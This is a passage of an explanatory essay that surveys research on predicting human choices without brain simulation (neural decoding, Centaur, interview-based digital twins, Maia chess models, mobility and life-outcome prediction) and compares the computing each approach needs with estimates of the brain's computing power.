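| Shape of the hand (Katsuki and colleagues) | Rock, paper or scissors | About 0.03 seconds before the hand finishes | Wins every game | 33% |
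| 512 neurons (Fried and colleagues) | A movement is coming | 0.5 seconds before the reported urge | Nearly 90% | 50% |
| The same 512 neurons | A movement is coming | 1 second before the reported urge | Over 70% | 50% |
| Brain scan (Soon and colleagues) | Left or right button | 7 seconds before the reported decision | About 60% | 50% |

Accuracy falls as the horizon grows, but the table doesn't show how fast, because these experiments differ in what they predict and how they measure it. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Fried and colleagues, which use the same neurons and method. Even there, drift may have inflated the accuracy at both horizons.

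None of these predictions takes much computing. A simple program that multiplies the activity of each of 512 neurons by a weight and adds up the results needs about 1,000 operations per prediction, whereas Carlsmith's estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Premise 4 is therefore false for very short horizons, because a machine can predict some actions well without a simulation nearly as detailed as a brain.

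But the program needs so little because the person's brain is already forming the choice, and the program only has to recognise it. It can't predict a choice that hasn't begun to form. Predicting at dawn what John Smith will cook at seven requires a horizon of two hours, about a thousand times longer than the 7 seconds Soon and colleagues reported. John may still be asleep at dawn, with no decision in his brain for a scanner to detect.

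## How well are people predicted by models that simulate no brain?

Learned models work from records of past behaviour and don't need a decision to be forming in anyone's brain, so a forecaster can predict John Smith's breakfast while Smith is still asleep. One of the earliest such models, which the mathematician Claude Shannon described in a 1953 Bell Labs memo, had a memory of about 16 bits.

Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) describes a game in which a machine secretly predicts whether a person will move a lever left or right, and the person then moves it. The machine scores a point if the prediction is correct, and the person scores one if it is wrong. Someone who chose each move by tossing a coin would win half the points in the long run. But people find it hard to be random, so the machine is difficult to beat.

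According to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, the machine has only eight states. Each state records whether the player won or lost each of the last two rounds, and whether they changed sides in between. For each state, the machine stores what the player did the last two times it came up. Suppose that the last two times a player lost, changed sides and lost again, they then changed back. The next time this happens, the machine predicts that they will change back again. If they had changed back only one of those two times, it would guess at random.

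### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on a far larger scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built their model, Centaur, by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text, with the instructions, every choice and its result.

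Centaur gives a probability to each option a person could choose next. Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by:

score = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability Centaur gave to the option the person chose. A lower score is better, and giving two options 50 per cent each scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44 on the choices of the tenth of participants kept back for testing. It would get the same score by giving the chosen option 64 per cent every time, since e^(−0.44) is about 0.64. The table converts the other averages in the same way.

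| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Models designed for such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar experiment with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options, after training on two or on more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. In the logical reasoning experiment, Centaur did better than Llama, but if people chose from five answers, giving each a 20 per cent probability would have done slightly better than Centaur. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five.

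Centaur mostly predicts what a typical person would do after making a given series of choices. It can adjust to someone who has taken risks in earlier rounds, but its first predictions are the same for everybody. Binz and colleagues say their data neglect individual differences, and they hope to add information such as age and personality traits.

### One choice ahead or a whole session ahead

In these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time. After each prediction, the researchers added the person's real choice to the text and had the model predict the next one. To predict a whole session before it starts, a forecaster has to feed the model's own choices back into it instead.

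A rule can be much more accurate when it predicts one choice at a time than when it predicts a whole sequence in advance. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times, playing the left one for the first 55 rounds and the right one for the remaining 45. A rule that predicts "the same as last time" is right in 98 of the last 99 rounds. If it must predict all those rounds after seeing only the first, it gives "left" every time and misses the last 45.

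Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. In their test, one slot machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these rates swapped after 50 rounds. People generally change machines a few rounds after a swap. When Centaur played by itself, its choices shifted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. The original Llama predicted single choices less well than Centaur but played the whole game more like a person.

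Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself in three other experiments. In one, its average score was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8. That experiment was designed to detect a pattern in how people choose: they explore more when they have more rounds left. Namazova and colleagues ran the same experiment and found that Centaur didn't show this pattern. A model can therefore match people's average score while making its choices in a different way.

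Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data. A model designed for the task beat Centaur both at predicting the next choice and at playing by itself. They add that the usual comparison is unfair to specialised models, because researchers normally fit such models to each person separately.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order to always choose the option labelled J. Centaur should then have predicted people badly, but it still did better than the specialised models on all four. With everything removed except the list of past choices, it did better on two. It did best with the original instructions, so they affect its predictions. But much of its success seems to come from patterns in the choices themselves, such as whether people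 tend to repeat or alternate, which Shannon's machine also used.

Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that the model must work as people do because it matches their behaviour. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less for forecasting. They even count against premise 4, since a model that lacks the mechanisms of human thought can still predict many choices.

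Some of those choices may need very little modelling. In one experiment, people had to pick one of two products, each with good or bad ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to help find a simple rule that combines the number of good ratings with extra weight for the more reliable experts. The rule takes only a few additions and multiplications, and it fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes short programs like this rule, and reports that the programs matched or beat Centaur.

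### A thousand people and their interviews

Predicting what a particular person will do requires information about them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewees talked about their lives, from childhood onwards, and their views on society. They also answered surveys and played games for money, and repeated both two weeks later.

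Park and colleagues gave a language model one person's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to answer further questions as that person would. They removed questions that largely repeated something in the interview. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The results are learned models, although Park and colleagues call them "simulations".

For 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, they got these results:

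| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic facts such as age and gender | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
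| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, gender, race and politics were hardly more accurate than assuming they would give the most common answer. Using the interview and survey together raised accuracy 13.5 percentage points above that baseline, about two-thirds of the way to the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

Much of this came from ordinary inference. The interviews contained the answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring another four. For example, someone who says they are a full-time student probably doesn't have a boss. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy with interviews alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

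### The ceiling set by inconsistency

People don't always repeat their own answers, as the last row of the table shows, and a model can't fairly be expected to predict the answers that change. Researchers therefore often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. On that scale, the model given interviews and surveys scores 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or 92 per cent. But giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent on the same scale, so a model can score highly while learning little about each person.

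People's consistency isn't quite a ceiling either. Suppose that whenever someone asks John whether he trusts his neighbours, he has a 90 per cent chance of saying yes. Two of his answers agree if both are yes or both are no, which happens with probability:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A forecaster who always predicts yes is right about John 90 per cent of the time, which is more often than his own earlier answer is. If every survey question had two possible answers, everyone wavered equally on all of them, and people repeated their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, a forecaster could be right about 88 per cent of the time.

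To beat that, she would have to know which way John will waver. An emulation might help if the cause of his wavering is something that lasts, such as a bad mood that began the day before, but it wouldn't help if the cause is chaotic activity in his brain at the moment he answers.

### The same person in a new situation

Park and colleagues' models did much worse on the games, such as one in which a player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The researchers converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The model with surveys and two-hour interviews about people's lives had an error of 0.29, so the interviews didn't help. The players were fairly consistent, as their own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21.

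One reason is that the models chose too rationally, staying closer than people do to the choice that earns the most. What people say about themselves may also be a poor guide to what they do with real money.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins" in a broader range of new situations. A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about one person and asked to answer as they would. Earlier work had built twins of about 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. These twins were 71.7 per cent accurate on questions held back from the same surveys, or about 88 per cent as accurate as people's own repeated answers (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026).

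Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and compared 164 of their responses with those of their twins. They calculated accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If someone chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins'.

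| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The personal information raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model with none, and did not improve it significantly over the 14 demographic facts. It helped more with the correlation, which depends on whether the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is wrong by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is wrong by the same amount, but it correctly places the second person as feeling less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

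The twins also varied less than the real people in 154 of the 164 responses. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to give it when their human counterparts didn't. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and twins built on Centaur did worse.

Some of the twins' apparent successes may come from published research. People tend to stick with a preselected option, a tendency psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a newly designed one. The language model's training data probably included descriptions of the first experiment.

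The models do better at predicting the average person. Across the 164 responses, the twins' average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking eight to ten people at random. In Park and colleagues' models, the effects of five psychology experiments also came out in almost the right order of size, but the typical effect was about five times too large.

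Newer language models may have reduced part of the problem. Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to a model with no personal information than to the people they represented. With Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues' models matched the person's answer 73 per cent of the time and the answer of a model without personal information only 64 per cent of the time. But Park and colleagues compared answers to survey questions about attitudes, which are closer to what people discuss in an interview than many of Peng and colleagues' new tasks were.

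A model can have a low average error without predicting how individuals differ. If most people score about 3 out of 5 for extraversion, a model that gives everybody a 3 has a small average error, but it is two points off for the most outgoing people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models could predict people's personality scores from text those people had written. Many of the predictions stayed close to the population average. The clearest exceptions came from GPT-4, and only for some traits.

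### Predicting a chess player's next move

Chess provides a more exact test, because websites store millions of games and every move is unambiguous. After the opening, most positions are new, so a model can't look up what people played before. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

The first successful models of this kind were the Maia programs. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that they predicted between 46 and 52 per cent of human chess moves, depending on the players' skill. The strongest chess programs, Stockfish and Leela, never got above 46 per cent, because they look for the best move and people often play another one. Adding a search for good moves made Maia's predictions worse.

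*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, Maia-3, which predicts 57.1 per cent of moves from the current position, the seven positions before it and the two players' ratings. The researchers tested it on 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out the first ten moves of each game and any moves made in a rush at the end. The best earlier model reached 55.9 per cent with more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3. GPT-3.5, a general language model with about 2,000 times as many parameters as Maia-3, reached 53.7 per cent.

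These models predict what a typical player of a given strength would do. Predicting a particular player takes records of that player's games. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) raised an older Maia's accuracy from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent using only 20 games by each player. They first trained the model on players with long records, then matched each new player to one with a similar style. Training on more games can help more. *Matilda* (2026) reports that an earlier method gained 4 to 5 percentage points, but that method needed at least 5,000 games per player.

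Most of what a model can predict about a move comes from the position and the player's strength. Players also have individual styles, and researchers have reliably identified people from a few of their games, but knowing who is playing improves the predictions only a little.

Nobody knows how close 57 per cent is to the highest possible accuracy. Suppose that in some position John would play one move 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. Even a model that gave exactly those probabilities could predict his move correctly only 60 per cent of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual measure for ignoring this natural variation. Experimenters can't measure the variation by putting John in the same position repeatedly, because he would remember it.

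### Where people will be

In *Limits of predictability in human mobility* (2010), Song and colleagues found a much higher figure, a "potential predictability" of 93 per cent in the movements of mobile phone users. The data covered 50,000 people for three months, according to Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010).

The 93 per cent is an upper limit that the researchers calculated from the entropy of each person's movements. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If someone visits N places, the highest possible accuracy Π follows from:

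entropy = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

H(Π) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability Π. For a person who visits nine places, an entropy of about 0.58 bits gives a limit of 93 per cent. The formula doesn't provide a method that reaches this limit.

*From A to B* (2016) points out that the 93 per cent figure is also about where someone will be in the next period, such as an hour. People stay in the same place for most of the day. If John goes out once a day and comes back a few hours later, a forecaster who always predicts that he will be where he was an hour earlier is right for 22 hours out of 24, or 92 per cent of the time. But she never predicts when he will leave or where he will go. We therefore learn little from the 93 per cent figure about how well anyone can predict the decisions that most forecasters care about.

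Visits to new places are also hard to predict. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, a study of more than 400 people, found that these first-time visits were a key limit on accuracy. A model that uses only John's past locations can't predict which new restaurant he will try on Friday.

### How lives turn out

Predictions are weakest when they span years. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes for American families, such as a child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, from the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict the outcomes by age 15.

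Even the best predictions were poor. Their squared error was about a fifth lower than that from predicting the average for everyone on grades and material hardship, and only about a twentieth lower on the other four outcomes. A simple model based on four facts about each family did almost as well.

The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method. If one team badly mispredicted a child's grades, the other teams usually did too. This suggests that a cleverer method wouldn't have helped much with the same data.

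Brain scans of the children and parents might have captured some of what the surveys missed, such as a determination to do better at school. But a parent's layoff may depend on an employer's finances, and an eviction on a landlord. Even a perfect emulation of everyone in the family would not include the employer's finances or the landlord, so a forecaster would also have to simulate or otherwise predict a large part of the world around the family.

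### What a prediction costs to compute

A language model does about two operations for each of its parameters, a multiplication and an addition, whenever it processes a token. For a model the size of Centaur, that is:

2 × 70 × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token

The model performs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to make a prediction that requires processing 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten seconds of brain activity is equivalent to 10¹⁶ operations, about 70 times as many.

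Many predictions take much less computation. Binz and colleagues' experiments average about 24 tokens per choice, so Centaur needs around 3 × 10¹² operations to predict each new choice if the computer keeps its earlier results. Maia-3 has 79 million parameters and treats the board's 64 squares as tokens, so predicting a move takes about 2 × 79 × 10⁶ × 64, or 10¹⁰, operations.

| Computation | Operations |
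|---|---|
| Maia-3, one chess move | 10¹⁰ |
| Centaur, one choice | 3 × 10¹² |
| 70-billion-parameter model, 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten seconds | 10¹⁶ |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eight hours | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Learned models save the most computation when the horizon is long. To predict John's breakfast from the night before, a simulation has to compute all eight hours in between, while a learned model can go straight from a description of John to probabilities for each dish. If the description takes 1,000 tokens, the simulation needs about 200,000 times as many operations. This saving doesn't make the learned model's prediction accurate. The Fragile Families teams also used very little computation to predict six years ahead, and their predictions were poor.

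These models are also too small to be brain-scale simulations, even if predicting people's words or choices leads a language model to represent something about their thoughts. Centaur has 70 billion parameters and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so each parameter would have to represent more than 1,400 synapses.

But the comparison depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten seconds of a brain take 10¹⁴ operations, slightly fewer than the model needs for 1,000 tokens. Long descriptions also reduce the model's advantage. Peng and colleagues gave each twin about 128,000 characters of personal information. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations to process those roughly 32,000 tokens once, about half of the 10¹⁶ that ten seconds of a brain take at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. However, an emulation of John would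 probably need far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would increase the model's advantage.

Training is a much larger cost. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model:

3 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 200 years to do as many operations as Llama's initial training. Turning Llama into Centaur added little computation, since it took about five days on a single A100. The initial training happens only once, so its share of the computation per prediction falls as the model makes more predictions. Spread over six billion predictions, it comes to about 10¹⁵ operations each, which is what the brain would do in one second.

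The training also relied on work that human brains had already done, because the models learned from text that people wrote and choices that people made. Learned weather models similarly train on records that physics-based simulations helped to produce. A forecaster with no records of what people wrote and chose couldn't train a model like Centaur.

Predictions that use little computing are less accurate than the ones an emulation is supposed to provide. The comparison shows that an agent can get useful probabilities about people without using a brain's worth of computing for each prediction. It doesn't show how much computing an exact prediction would take, or whether one is possible. Gains from larger models can also shrink quickly. Maia-3 predicts 55.4 per cent of moves with 5 million parameters, 56.6 per cent with 23 million, and 57.1 per cent with 79 million, so making the model about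 16 times larger added only 1.7 percentage points. A larger model or more games by the same player might reduce the remaining errors if they come from habits and plans that the model misses, but no amount of extra computing will remove them if they come mostly from players' own inconsistency.
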